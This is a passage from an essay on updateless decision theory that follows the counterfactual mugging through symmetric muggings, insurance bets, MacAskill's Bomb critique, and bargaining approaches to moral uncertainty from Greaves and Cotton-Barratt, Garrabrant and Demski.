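Leong then raised the stakes with a case in which you must let someone cut off your hand, and in the other branch this would have saved your life. Leong thought the argument for paying might persuade people to give up $100 but perhaps not to undergo torture. The defender compared the case to one between two people. You can save someone's life by losing a hand, and if your life had been the one in danger, that person would have accepted serious injury to save you, relying on you to do the same.

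If the coin is fair, most people would accept that bargain before the toss, because losing a life is worse than losing a hand. They become reluctant only afterward. The comparison is also less apt than it looks, because the person whose life you save is alive to benefit from it. An example in the comments on *Counterfactual Mugging* has the same feature. Only two tickets remain in a $10,000 lottery, and one wins. You are away, so your friend Bob buys you one for $100. It loses, and he asks for his money back. Most people would pay him, but one reader pointed out that they may do so for the sake of the friendship.

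### When both branches gain

Leong was eventually persuaded by a different argument, the symmetric mugging, which LessWrong's reference entry credits independently to Leong and the user cousin_it. Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, and an agent that pays always ends up $9,900 richer. An agent that ignores the other branch gets nothing. Cousin_it could think of no opposite case, in which the agent that ignores other branches is certain to get more.

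Critics answered that the agent need not care about its counterfactual self, because it can expect to choose the same way after heads as after tails, so paying in effect secures its own $10,000. Leong accepted this and suggested asking for $200 after tails but only $100 after heads. An agent could then consistently pay one amount and not the other, so a payer would need a reason to consider whole policies. An agent that pays either way still gains $9,900 after heads and $9,800 after tails.

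The symmetric game gives an agent good reason to choose policies, but only if both selves gain. If Omega asked for more than $10,000 on one side, paying would leave that side worse off, and the argument would no longer apply.

Abram Demski had made a related distinction in *Two Types of Updatelessness* (2018). In "all-upside" cases, updateless reasoning benefits the same self who does it. Suppose a weak predictor leaves a large prize only for agents it expects to turn down a small extra payment. A more powerful agent can work out what the predictor has done and take the extra payment either way. Even the weak predictor can foresee this, so it leaves no prize. The agent would do better to choose its policy without working out the prediction. The counterfactual mugging is a "mixed-upside" case, where the gain goes to other possible selves. Demski thought a theory could give firm guarantees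 in all-upside cases but would need something messier for mixed-upside ones, and that each type might need its own mechanism.

A commenter objected that this would not last. If someone offers today to turn an agent into one that pays Omega tomorrow, the agent should accept under ordinary expected utility theory, so any capable agent would end up fully updateless. The reply was that full updatelessness may be impossible when the uncertain matter is a mathematical fact, such as whether some huge number is prime. The agent has to know enough mathematics to understand the game but not enough to know the answer, and there is no clear line between the two.

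The prior also matters when the reward is large. Paying $10 so that a counterfactual self receives $1 million is worthwhile only if the branch where that self exists had a prior probability of at least about one in 100,000. A commenter under Demski's post warns against paying when the agent's own prior made that branch far less likely than this and only Omega considered it more likely.

### Betting on the coin first

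Cousin_it's second argument in the 2019 discussion goes further by turning the original mugging into a game where the agent gains in both branches. Suppose the agent can bet on Omega's coin beforehand at even odds. It bets $5,050 on tails and pays Omega if asked.

| What the agent does | After heads | After tails |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses, no bet | $0 | $0 |
| Pays, no bet | +$10,000 | −$100 |
| Refuses, bets $5,050 on tails | −$5,050 | +$5,050 |
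| Pays, bets $5,050 on tails | +$4,950 | +$4,950 |

The same holds if the agent already wanted to bet. Say a refuser bets X dollars on heads, and so ends with X after heads and −X after tails. A payer who bets X − 5,050 on heads instead ends with

10,000 + (X − 5,050) = X + 4,950 after heads, and

−100 − (X − 5,050) = −X + 4,950 after tails.

The payer ends up $4,950 richer whichever way the coin lands. No refuser can do better than a payer in both cases, because a refuser's two results always add up to zero, while a payer's add up to $9,900.

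Anyone who prefers more money to less will want the extra $4,950, so their risk aversion no longer matters. In general, if Omega asks for d and would give r times d, a bet of ½(r + 1)d on tails leaves the agent ½(r − 1)d better off whichever way the coin lands. At Nesov's odds, an agent with $100,000 and logarithmic utility refuses any demand above $99,000 without a bet, but with one it can agree to pay $99,900 and gain about $4.9 million in both branches.

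The bet also removes most of the disagreement about what the selves owe each other. The self who sees tails now ends up better off than if there had been no game and no bet, so keeping to the arrangement passes Gauthier's stricter test, and a bargain between the selves can succeed. The agent is still tempted to refuse Omega after tails, because it has already won its bet and would be $100 richer. But an agent that would refuse loses $5,050 after heads, since Omega foresees the refusal.

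To insure with a bet, the agent must know about the game before the toss, and Leong objected that in the original case it does not. It must also find someone who will take the bet at fair odds. For the $99,900 demand, the bet comes to about $5 million, which an agent that owns $100,000 could cover after heads only with Omega's money, so the other party would have to trust both Omega and the agent. Finally, the stakes must be things that people can exchange, because money won on a bet can't make up for a hand or a life the way it makes up for money paid to Omega. A limit on sacrifices is therefore most relevant where the agent has no way to insure.

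### Copies with a shared account

In July 2026 a LessWrong post linked the mugging to a puzzle by the user Psy-Kosh. In that puzzle, a coin toss determines how many members of a group have to decide for all of them, so being asked to decide is evidence about how the coin landed.

In the post's version there are ten identical copies of you with one bank account. After tails, Omega gives nine of them a green marble, and after heads only one. It offers those with a marble a deal that costs the account $1 if the coin landed tails and adds $5 if it landed heads. Before the toss, a policy of accepting is worth

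½ × $5 − ½ × $1 = $2.

Now suppose you get a marble. This is nine times as likely after tails, so you give tails a probability of 0.9, and the deal is worth

0.1 × $5 − 0.9 × $1 = −$0.40.

You planned to accept, but now you want to refuse. If the share of copies with a marble is q after tails and 1 − q after heads, the updated value of accepting is 5 − 6q dollars, which is negative when q is above 5/6. The policy of accepting is worth $2 for every q. When q reaches 1, the problem becomes the counterfactual mugging with smaller sums, because nobody gets a marble after heads and Omega has to go by what a copy with a marble would have chosen.

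People who would keep to the plan when nine out of ten copies have a marble therefore need a reason to abandon it when all ten do. One possible reason is that you might still be the copy who sees a marble after heads at q = 0.9, but you can't be at q = 1. An updateless agent would not change its decision because of that difference.

The shared account, though, leaves out why large stakes are troubling in the mugging, which is that one self loses money for another's benefit. The copies own everything together, so they should follow the plan at any scale, just as a team should play its best strategy. The post adds that a simulated copy need not care about the person outside the simulation, but that a rational agent would change itself so that its copies cared about each other. That change would make the selves a team, but until then they can still be separate claimants.

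### A bomb in plain sight

William MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019) presents the best-known attack on paying at any stakes, which uses a tiny probability and a terrible loss. Functional decision theory (FDT), from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, is a close relative of UDT. An FDT agent treats its choice as fixing the output of a procedure that a predictor may also have run. *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems*, a defence from August 2025, compares this to predicting that a calculator will answer 76 to 34 + 42, where you and the calculator both depend on the same function.

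Bomb* is an adaptation of this case. In MacAskill's original, you are the last person in the universe, and you must pay $100 to take the right-hand box, instead of spending hours cleaning. The predictor, now long dead, made its prediction by simulating you. It wrote in a note that it expected you to take the right-hand box and so put the bomb in the left-hand one.

Under FDT you take the left-hand box. With the same error rate as in Bomb*, this is the better policy for anyone who values their life at less than 10²⁴ × $100, or $10²⁶. This attitude is not unusual, since people accept far greater risks of death when they drive across town to save a few dollars.

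MacAskill thinks the recommendation refutes the theory. He proposes a principle called Guaranteed Payoffs, under which you should choose the act that brings you most whenever you are certain what each act will bring you. You can see the bomb, so by this principle you should pay the $100.

Guaranteed Payoffs applies whatever the stakes, although the horror of burning to death makes it more persuasive. It would rule out taking the left-hand box if the bomb were a $101 fine, and it rules out paying Omega even one cent. Anyone who would pay Omega $100 but still avoid the bomb therefore needs a different justification.

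One defender of FDT compared the complaint to that of a gambler who takes a bet with odds of a trillion trillion to one in their favour, loses, and then calls the bet irrational. A critic replied that you should do what is best in the situation you are actually in. In MacAskill's version, the predictor runs a simulation, which complicates the case because a person looking at the bomb may wonder whether they are the simulated one. Bomb* leaves the method of prediction unspecified to avoid this.

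The essay that introduced Bomb* also tries to make taking the left-hand box easier to understand. Its author suggests that supporters of FDT have a theory of commitment, separate from the theory of rational choice. Everyone agrees that binding yourself in advance can be beneficial, so you could commit now, once and for all, to doing whatever it would have been good to have committed to. Someone who has done this and then sees the bomb does not have to believe that burning is rational or that they can change the past. They take the box out of loyalty to their past self, terrified and in tears, because breaking faith would be worse. The author considers it an empirical question whether people could keep such a commitment, and illustrates the ability this requires with people who decide at night to get up early and then do.

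This explains what might move the later self to act, which a calculation of averages does not. But loyalty between people normally has limits. Nobody expects a friend to burn to death to save them $100, even if the friend once promised to do anything for them. A person could make the same general commitment but exclude acts that would kill them. Judged by the prior, anyone who values their life at less than $10²⁶ does better without this exception. The predictor would foresee it and put a bomb in the left-hand box, so the person would pay $100 in almost every case to avoid one chance in 10²⁴ of death.

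## Bargaining in place of averaging, 2019 to 2022

Most defenders of updateless decision theory weight an agent's branches by probability and add them up, although Dai's theory does not require this. Two proposals, from 2019 and 2022, replace this kind of sum with bargaining within one agent. The 2019 proposal is about moral theories and never mentions Omega. The 2022 proposal covers any conflicting preferences within an agent, which may include those of its counterfactual selves.

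### Moral theories as parties

A donor may be unsure whether an animal's suffering matters as much as a person's, and still have to choose a charity. The most popular advice is to maximise expected choiceworthiness. For each option, the donor multiplies its value under each moral theory by their credence in that theory, meaning how likely they think it is to be true, and adds up the results.

Averaging treats doubt about morality like doubt about a coin toss. It also requires a common scale, so that the donor can compare a gain under one theory with a loss under another. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025) point out in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* that dollars measure every result in a casino, but moral theories may have no common scale.

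Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, instead treat each theory as a party to a bargain. The agent chooses the option that maximises

(u₁ − d₁)^p₁ × (u₂ − d₂)^p₂ × …,

where u₁ is the option's expected value under theory 1, d₁ is the value under theory 1 of failing to agree, and p₁ is the agent's credence in theory 1. This is Nash's formula with credences as powers. Like Nash's original, it needs no common scale. Nor does it matter if the agent lists the same theory twice and divides its credence between the two copies, because the powers add up to the same total.

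### When one theory has more at stake

Suppose there are only two options, and each of two theories favours a different one. The agent can also randomise, choosing theory 1's favourite with probability λ. As the disagreement point, take the worse of the two options under each theory. If the gap between the options is G₁ under theory 1 and G₂ under theory 2, the expected gains are λG₁ and (1 − λ)G₂, and the agent maximises

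(λG₁)^p₁ × ((1 − λ)G₂)^p₂.

The gaps only multiply the whole expression by a constant, so they don't affect the best λ, which is p₁. An agent with 60% credence in theory 1 therefore follows it 60% of the time, whether the stakes under theory 2 are trivial or catastrophic. An agent that averages would follow theory 2 whenever G₂ is more than 1.5 times G₁.

In a choice like this, lopsided stakes (sense b) have no effect on the outcome of bargaining. Stakes matter again when there is a third option. Suppose each theory's favourite option is worth 1 under that theory and 0 under the other, and a compromise is worth 0.7 under both. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt show that the agent then picks the compromise at any credence between 30% and 70%.

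Ignoring the size of the gaps partly protects against what philosophers call fanaticism, in which a tiny probability of something enormous determines every decision. In one of Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's examples, a woman is almost sure that insects feel nothing. But about 10¹⁹ insects are alive at any time, more than a billion for every person, so averaging may require her to spend nearly all her time and money on them. If her credence that insects can suffer is one in a million, the bargain above gives them a millionth of her budget, or a one-in-a-million chance of all of it.

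The protection against fanaticism depends on the disagreement point. Suppose an agent has 99% credence in an ordinary theory and 1% in an extreme one. Under the ordinary theory, the extreme theory's favourite option is 1 unit worse than the best option, and failing to agree is 100 units worse still. Under the extreme theory, failing to agree is no worse than the ordinary theory's favourite. The Nash solution then selects the extreme theory's favourite, because the ordinary theory has so much more to lose from a breakdown. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also doubt that avoiding fanaticism is always a virtue. They cite the philosopher Nick Beckstead's argument that any decision theory that avoids it must sometimes reject a very slightly lower chance of success, however large the prize offered in return.

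### What counts as failing to agree

Moral theories don't actually negotiate, so we can't observe what would happen if they failed to agree, which bargaining theory calls the disagreement point. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest several candidates. One is the worst available result for each theory. Another is a lottery that selects each theory's top-ranked option with a probability equal to the agent's credence in that theory. The agent could also use a fixed outcome, such as doing nothing.

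Their example of a grant-maker with four applications shows how much this choice matters. The grant-maker is undecided between a theory on which all sentient animals count and one on which only humans do. The last two columns give the Nash products for equal credences, without the powers, which don't affect the ranking when they are equal. The disagreement point is the worst available result under each theory.

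| Proposal | Value if all animals count | Value if only humans count | Product with the first three proposals | Product with all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash for poor communities | 10 | 10 | 0 | 600 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Eradicating a disease locally | 15 | 9 | 45 | 585 |
| Migraine research that harms rats | −50 | 0 | not available | 0 |

Nobody would fund the migraine research, since other proposals are better under both theories. But adding it to the options changes the winner from the disease project to the cash. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest avoiding this by ignoring such options when setting the disagreement point. Versions of expected choiceworthiness that set the exchange rate between theories by the spread of their values have the same problem and a similar remedy.

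Kaczmarek and colleagues start from the intuition that a donor with 30% credence in a theory should spend 30% of their money as that theory recommends. Following this literally can waste all the money. In their example, one theory favours paying for fertility treatment and another favours paying for contraception, so equal donations cancel out. Both theories rank malaria nets above this result, and Kaczmarek and colleagues think the donor should give all the money to nets. Bargaining between the theories can produce that outcome. But in the Omega case, letting each party control its own resources would allow the self who sees tails to keep its $100.

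### One bargain or many

Bargaining can also give different answers depending on how many choices the agent considers together. In Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's example, Jenny must either kill one person or let two die, and must give $1 million either to reduce the risk of human extinction or to help homeless people. She has equal credence in a utilitarian theory and in common-sense morality. The table lists the value of each combination under both theories, with the utilitarian value first.

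| | Kill one | Let two die |
|---|---|---|
| Money for extinction risk | 10, −10 | 9, 9 |
| Money for homeless people | −9, −9 | −10, 10 |

If Jenny makes two separate bargains, she tosses a fair coin for each choice, and the expected result is 0 under both theories. If she makes one bargain over all four combinations, she lets the two people die and spends the money on extinction risk, which is worth 9 under both. The single bargain follows each theory on the choice that has higher stakes under that theory. An agent that averages would choose the same options whether it made the choices together or separately.

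Greaves and Cotton-Barratt count this against bargaining, because people cannot plan their whole lives as one decision and any smaller grouping of choices seems arbitrary. The same difficulty affects bargains between possible selves. In the symmetric mugging, both selves gain if they bargain over Omega's two requests together. If they bargain over each request separately, with refusing as the disagreement point, the self who has to pay vetoes it. How much one self gives up for another therefore depends on how many of the agent's possible encounters the bargain covers.

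### Caution about theories but not about coins

Maximising the product above is the same as maximising

p₁ log(u₁ − d₁) + p₂ log(u₂ − d₂) + ….

The logarithm makes the agent cautious when it is uncertain which moral theory is true. Suppose two theories have equal credence and a disagreement value of 0. One act has an expected value of 1.5 under both theories, and another has an expected value of 2 under one and 1 under the other. Both acts average 1.5, but the more even one has the larger product, 2.25 against 2.

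This caution does not extend to ordinary chance, because each u is already an average over whatever the agent doesn't know about the facts. Suppose a donor is torn between charities for poor people and charities for animals. If the value of each donation is proportional to its size, the bargain favours splitting the budget in proportion to credence, which many donors already want to do. But giving the whole budget to one charity, chosen by a suitably weighted coin toss, would satisfy the bargain equally well. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who want to split would be equally happy with the toss.

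For this reason, a bargain between moral theories limits how much of one theory's value is sacrificed for another's, but sets no special limit on how much an agent stakes on a coin flip. If Omega's game has positive expected value under every theory the agent takes seriously, none of those theories gives the agent a reason to refuse in advance, however much Omega demands.

In the 2019 paper, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively conclude that bargaining is worse than at least one version of maximising expected choiceworthiness, because of how it treats coin tosses and because its results depend on how the agent groups choices. They think fanaticism is the most plausible reason to disagree with them. In the published version, *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2024), they call it an open question which approach is better. In *Wheeling and dealing* (2022), Plant tentatively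 prefers bargaining, partly because it is less fanatical.

### Garrabrant's geometric mean

The mathematician Scott Garrabrant, who co-wrote *Embedded Agency*, proposed a more general form of internal bargaining. His series of posts *Geometric Rationality* (2022) brings together several techniques that maximise a geometric mean, including Nash bargaining and the Kelly rule for sizing bets. The geometric mean of two numbers is the square root of their product.

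In the version relevant here, an agent has several utility functions, with weights that add up to 1. It scores an option in two steps:

1. For each utility function, take the ordinary expectation over chance.
2. Take the weighted geometric mean of the results.

With two utility functions, the score is

(E[U₁])^w₁ × (E[U₂])^w₂.

If each utility function measures gains over a disagreement point, this is Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's formula. Garrabrant applies it to different people, different desires within one person, and versions of a person in different possible worlds, as well as to moral theories.

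Garrabrant presents this as an alternative to Harsanyi's way of choosing behind a veil of ignorance. Someone who averages utilities would give everything to a creature that got vast utility from each cookie, while someone who cares only about whoever is worst off would devote everything to a grouch whom nothing can please. Both problems arise from the size of the units on each person's utility scale, and that size doesn't change which option has the largest product.

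### Alice and Bob choose a city

In Garrabrant's main example, a married couple, Alice and Bob, are choosing where to live for the rest of their lives. Alice prefers Atlanta and Bob prefers Boston. Bob may also get a job in California, which he would like far more than either. Garrabrant gives no utilities, so the ones below are invented. Alice and Bob have equal weights, and the table shows the product of their utilities without the square root, which would not change the ranking.

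| City | Alice | Bob | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 5 | 2 | 10 |
| Boston | 2 | 8 | 16 |
| California | 2 | 40 | 80 |

If they must choose between Atlanta and Boston, Boston wins 16 to 10. Suppose there is an 80% chance that Bob gets the job, in which case they will move to California. They need to agree on a fallback in case he doesn't.

With Atlanta as the fallback, their expected utilities are

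- Alice: 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 5 = 2.6
- Bob: 0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 2 = 32.4

and the product is 84.24. With Boston as the fallback, they are

- Alice: 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 2 = 2
- Bob: 0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 8 = 33.6

and the product is only 67.2. Atlanta is now the better fallback. Bob already expects to do so well that losing Boston costs him less than 4% of his expected utility, while getting Atlanta raises Alice's by 30%.

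This violates the independence axiom. The couple prefers Boston to Atlanta, but the preference reverses when they mix each city with the same 80% chance of California. With these numbers, any chance of California above 1 in 19 reverses it. A couple that added up their utilities would choose Boston as the fallback whatever the chance of California.

They may also prefer a lottery to either city. Without the California job, a one-third chance of Atlanta and a two-thirds chance of Boston would give Alice an expected 3 and Bob an expected 6, for a product of 18. Diamond defended this preference for a coin toss on grounds of fairness.

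### Whether the couple can lose money

A trader might try to exploit the reversal. Suppose the couple start with Boston as their fallback. Before they hear about the job, the trader charges them a penny to change it to Atlanta. If Bob doesn't get the job, the trader offers to change it back for another penny. A couple that considers only what can still happen will accept, since Boston now wins 16 to 10. They have then paid two cents for the fallback they started with. If Bob gets the job, they have still lost the first penny.

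An updateless couple refuses the second trade. They chose Atlanta as part of a policy that gave Bob an 80% chance of California, and they still count that chance after learning that he didn't get the job. Garrabrant thinks this would be reasonable even if they had never discussed a fallback. If Bob had accepted the job and the funding then disappeared overnight, they could ask what they would have agreed to beforehand and do that. Meacham's rule leads to the same choice.

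The couple thus avoids the kind of money pump that Gustafsson uses to defend independence, but Bob, who has just lost the job he wanted most, now has to live in his least favourite city because of a branch that never happened.

One reader of Garrabrant's post argued that the couple could do better by insuring each other, with Bob compensating Alice for moving where he wants. Garrabrant agreed that if they could transfer utility freely at a fixed exchange rate, they should maximise the sum and make a side payment. The example assumes that they cannot, because few payments could make up for a lifetime in the wrong city. Betting on Omega's coin has the same limitation.

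Another reader thought the couple did not really violate independence, because their utility function could treat "Boston after Bob missed the job" as a different outcome from "Boston when there was never a job". But with such a function, an expected-utility maximiser's best fallback would not depend on how likely the job had been. Alice and Bob would choose Boston if the job had a 1% chance and Atlanta if it had an 80% chance. To represent this, each outcome's description would have to include the probability of what didn't happen.

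### Which uncertainties separate selves

Bargaining gives an agent a reason to refuse Omega only if the heads and tails branches count as different selves. Garrabrant's formula first takes the ordinary expectation over chance events, including the coin toss. An agent with one utility function therefore has nothing to bargain over, and pays whenever it would under UDT. An agent with several utility functions also pays if a policy of paying raises its expected utility under each of them.

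The result changes if the self who sees heads and the self who sees tails are separate parties with equal weights. Suppose each starts W units above the zero point of its utility scale, and Omega demands d units after tails in return for r times d after heads. The agent then pays when

(W + rd)(W − d) > W².

This is the condition for an agent with logarithmic utility of wealth, except that W and d now measure utility instead of dollars. At Nesov's odds, the self who sees tails gives up at most 99% of its distance from zero. Concave utility in money could not provide such a limit.

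Garrabrant gives a reason for sometimes counting versions of one person separately. Suppose two-thirds of you wants to save the world and one-third wants to play video games. You are equally likely to be in any of five worlds, and an hour of saving the world achieves twice as much in world 2 as in world 1, three times as much in world 3, and so on. Garrabrant compares treating your desire for games as one party across all five worlds with treating it as five parties that share its weight equally.

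| World | Time for games with one games party | Time for games with five games parties |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 100% | 50% |
| 3 | none | 33% |
| 4 | none | 25% |
| 5 | none | 20% |

With one party, you spend no time on games in worlds 3 to 5, because playing in the other two worlds makes up for it. With five parties, you always spend some time on games in those worlds. If one world had far more at stake than the others, you would play less there, but you would still play some.

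Garrabrant thinks five parties is more accurate, because the part of you that wants to play cares mostly about playing in the world it is in. Before learning which world that was, it would choose an equal share in each over a larger total concentrated in a few. Garrabrant leaves the desire to save the world as a single party, because someone may care just as much about a world they are not in.

In Omega's coin toss, the limit would then depend on what the money is for. If you would give it all to charity and you care equally about people in both branches, you should average over the two outcomes and pay however large the stakes are. If you would spend it on your own comfort and you care mainly about the self you turn out to be, the branches may be separate parties, in which case the limit applies.

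Separating the branches also changes what Alice and Bob should do. Suppose we count the couple who get the job and the couple who don't as four people instead of two. The two people in California have the same utilities whichever fallback the couple choose, so they no longer affect the decision. The couple should again choose Boston, as they would if California had never been possible. Being fair to all four selves therefore removes the violation of independence that came from being fair to Alice and Bob over their whole prospects.

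Garrabrant offers no general rule for deciding which parties are separate, and thinks it depends on context. Averaging utilities within a group lets some members gain at the expense of others. You might accept this among your own desires but not within your family, or within your country but not between branches. One member's huge stakes can dominate everything if the groups are too large, but you may never pursue any goal efficiently if they are too small.

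Readers suggested averaging over parties that share a utility function or would willingly sacrifice for each other, and bargaining between the rest. The two selves in the mugging would often form one group under this test, since they have the same values and measure them on the same scale. The test supports a limit only for someone who would not willingly make the sacrifice, so it may just restate the disagreement about whether to pay.

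### Where to put zero

Any geometric mean depends on what counts as zero. Bob's preferences stay the same whether we double all his utilities or add 10 to each. Doubling them also leaves the couple's choices the same, but adding 10 makes the product 60 for Atlanta and 36 for Boston, so the couple chooses Atlanta even if California was never possible. Utilities can also be negative, and the product of two negative numbers is positive, so an option that is terrible for both people can get a high score.

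Nash measures each party's utility from the disagreement point and excludes any option that leaves somebody below it. Garrabrant similarly suggests setting zero at a default outcome that everyone can at least match. Alice and Bob might use what each would do if they separated. For Omega's game, the obvious default is what each self has if the agent refuses to pay, but then the self who sees tails again vetoes every payment.

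Another candidate for the zero point is the worst result each self can get from the two policies. That result comes from paying if the self sees tails and from refusing if it sees heads. If Omega's reward is proportional to the agent's chance of paying, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's result for two options then implies that the agent pays half the time, whatever the demand and the reward. Neither choice of zero makes the answer depend on the size of the stakes.

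Another reply restricts the method to quantities with a natural zero, such as wealth. This gives the selves a limit in sense (c), but logarithmic utility in money already sets the same limit without treating the branches as separate selves. The reply also doesn't help when the stakes are a hand or a life, which have no obvious zero.

If utility has a lower bound, the agent can set zero at the worst outcome it could face, so that no utility is negative. The limit then has little effect, because most losses are small compared with the distance to that outcome. Suppose an agent's life is at 0.60 on a scale from 0 for the worst possible outcome to 1 for the best, and losing its home would lower it to 0.50. If the risk depends on a fair coin, an agent that averages accepts it when the reward in the other branch would raise its life above 0.70, while an agent that uses the geometric mean needs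 a reward that would raise it above 0.72.

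## Repeated demands on a single coin flip, 2024

In Nesov's case, Omega asks for money once. In Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024), it asks every week. In the first week, as before, the coin has landed tails, Omega explains the arrangement, and you pay $100. A week later, Omega asks for another $100 and tells you that it is still using last week's toss and will ask for $100 every week forever. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given you $10,000 in every week for which it predicted that you would have paid after tails.

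You can afford $100 a week, and your utility is linear in money. You also discount later weeks, which keeps the totals finite.

### Why an updateless agent never stops

By its prior, an updateless agent values each week's arrangement at $4,950, the same as the original game. Nothing it learns later changes this figure. With a weekly discount factor of 0.99, the policy of always paying is worth

$4,950/(1 − 0.99) = $495,000

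by the prior, although it costs the self who sees tails $10,000 in present value. The agent could also pay for only ten weeks, or every second week. Since every payment adds to the total, none of these policies beats always paying. Demski therefore treats the endless game as the same decision as the single one, with more money involved. If UDT recommends paying once, it recommends paying forever.

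Demski suspects that many people who would pay in the first week will come to doubt that they should keep paying. At first the heads branch may feel like a real possibility. After a hundred weeks you have given away $10,000 for the sake of a world that never existed, and you may feel like a fool. For anyone who would still pay, Demski makes the problem harder by having Omega use a binary digit of π instead of a coin. If you haven't worked out the digit, you may think 0 and 1 are equally likely, but only one of them was ever possible.

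Some readers of the essay had no such doubts. One was happy to pay $100 a week for fifty years, a total of $260,000, against $26 million in the other branch. This reader complained only that an honest Omega would have mentioned the later demands at the start. Another would pay forever on a coin flip but never on a digit of π, because a different digit would conflict with other things we know. Demski accepted that the weekly demands persuade only people who already share the intuition, and thought a second example made the point better.

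### Lizard World

People who describe decision problems usually give the agent the probabilities. A real agent would have to learn from experience that Omega exists, predicts well and tells the truth. To learn this, it has to start with a broad prior. The standard example is Ray Solomonoff's, which gives some probability to every world that a computer program could generate, including many very strange ones.

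Demski asks you to suppose that your prior gave a probability of one half each to being born on Earth and in Lizard World. The lizards value updateful behaviour for its own sake. They will reward you richly if your policy is the one an updateful agent would follow if it ignored the reward. You find yourself on Earth, and Omega asks for $100.

If you are sure to meet Omega on Earth, a policy of paying gains $4,950 there on average but loses the lizards' reward. An updateless agent refuses Omega if that reward is worth more than $4,950, even when it can see that it is on Earth. If Lizard World had a prior probability of only 1 in 1,000, the reward would have to exceed 999 × $4,950, or about $4.9 million. A large enough reward in an imaginary world can therefore determine what the agent does on Earth. No-mega raised the same problem for Omega's game.

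One reader asked whether the problem was UDT or just a bad prior. An ordinary agent that strongly believes a god will reward it after death for never eating apples will also never eat one, and a reasonable prior would make such a god very unlikely. Demski replied that an agent that updates has more ways to recover. Evidence can make the god less likely, and people can correct the agent's estimates of what its actions are worth. Neither remedy helps under UDT, because only the prior probability of Lizard World counts.

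Another reader thought that worlds rewarding a behaviour might cancel out worlds punishing it. Demski conceded that the essay had overstated the danger, but doubted that everything would cancel. In many situations, an updateless agent with a broad prior would probably still be influenced more by worlds it isn't in than by what it knows about its own world.

People may not know what their own prior is, which complicates the obvious remedy of giving the agent a better one. Demski imagines designers who have narrowed the human prior down to two candidates and cannot tell which is right, though a superintelligent AI could. If acting on an even mixture of the two would be catastrophic according to the correct prior, the designers will want the AI to find out which is correct and drop the other. Demski thinks people are in the same position with their own beliefs, and should revise their prior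 as they learn more about what it ought to be.

This is a good reason to stop obeying the lizards. It is a much weaker reason to stop paying Omega, because the agent in the weekly game has found no mistake in its prior. The coin was fair, so one half was the right probability before the toss.

### Acting on old beliefs

Demski also considers making agents accept everything they have learned, but with a delay. Let P₀ be the agent's prior and Pₜ its beliefs after updating on everything it has observed up to week t. Under a condition Demski calls Eventual Learning, the agent in week t follows UDT with the prior P_f(t), where f(t) grows without limit. If f(t) = t, the agent is simply updateful, so Demski has a slower-growing function in mind.

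Suppose f(t) is a tenth of t. An agent that learns in week 1 that the coin landed tails begins to act on this in about week 10, so it pays Omega roughly ten times and then stops. If Omega tossed a new coin each week, the agent would keep paying even if refusing didn't affect its reputation, because the latest toss would always be too recent for it to act on.

This limits how long the agent keeps paying for a counterfactual self, but not how much it pays. The same agent would hand over a million dollars in week 1 if Omega's reward were 100 times as large, but would refuse to hand over one dollar in week 20.

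A stricter condition, which Demski calls Learning-UDT, requires the agent's decisions to end up best by P₀, P₁, P₂ and every later set of beliefs at once. No agent can meet it in the weekly game, because paying every time is best by P₀ and never paying is best by the beliefs formed after the toss. An agent could meet it only if its prior ruled out such games, and Demski concedes that such games are possible in reality.

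An imaginary opponent in the essay defends UDT, arguing that an updateless agent sacrifices something in its own branch only when it has a good reason, and that Eventual Learning makes it ignore that reason after a while. The opponent concludes that an agent that foresees this will want to change itself so that it never updates. Demski answers that a reason according to the prior is not always a good reason. Also, no one has proved that UDT agents would leave their own decision theory unchanged, and one reader argued that they would not.

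Demski uses Eventual Learning mainly to show that UDT and learning can conflict, and does not insist that rational agents satisfy it. A commenter on the essay agrees that no agent can be perfectly updateless and also learn, and proposes an agent that stays updateless about physical facts but learns about logical ones. This agent would keep paying Omega forever if the demands depended on a coin flip, but would eventually stop if they depended on a digit of π.

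### Five visits and $500

Demski also discusses an idea from Garrabrant and Diffractor that could explain why someone might give Omega $100 but not $100,000, which a delay cannot explain. The idea models the hypotheses in the agent's prior as parties bargaining over its policy, and their agreement determines how much weight each gets. Heads and tails might then get unequal weight even though the coin is fair. Hypotheses that agree to exchange $100 in one branch for $10,000 in the other need not agree to repeat that exchange without limit.

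In a footnote, Demski works through a small example. The agent has $500, and Omega will visit it five times, always going by the same toss. Each self wants as much money as possible. The disagreement point is $0 for both, so the Nash solution is the policy with the largest product of final wealth in the two branches. If the agent pays k times, the product is

(500 + 10,000k) × (500 − 100k).

| Payments | Wealth after heads | Wealth after tails | Product |
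|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 | 250,000 |
| 1 | $10,500 | $400 | 4,200,000 |
| 2 | $20,500 | $300 | 6,150,000 |
| 3 | $30,500 | $200 | 6,100,000 |
| 4 | $40,500 | $100 | 4,050,000 |
| 5 | $50,500 | $0 | 0 |

The agent pays twice and then refuses. A third payment would make the self who sees heads 49% richer, but it would take a third of what the self who sees tails has left, so the product of their wealth would fall slightly. An agent that maximized the average of their wealth would pay all five times and have nothing left after tails.

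A reader asked why the essay used repeated demands instead of one larger demand. Demski replied that repetition matters to the argument about learning and has nothing to do with the bargaining idea. But repetition does make a difference in the example, because it lets the agent choose how much to give. Suppose Omega came only once, asked for $400 and offered $40,000. Paying would give a product of 4,050,000 and refusing would give 250,000, so the agent would pay. Omega can thus get twice as much from the same agent by asking all at once. The agent would accept any single demand below $495, the same 99% limit that logarithmic utility gives.

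### The Kelly bet

If Omega accepts any amount, the agent can do slightly better than two payments of $100. Let W be its wealth and x the total it pays after tails. The product is

(W + 100x)(W − x),

and its derivative with respect to x is 99W − 200x. This is zero when x = 99W/200, so the agent pays 49.5% of its wealth. With $500 it pays $247.50, and ends with $25,250 after heads and $252.50 after tails.

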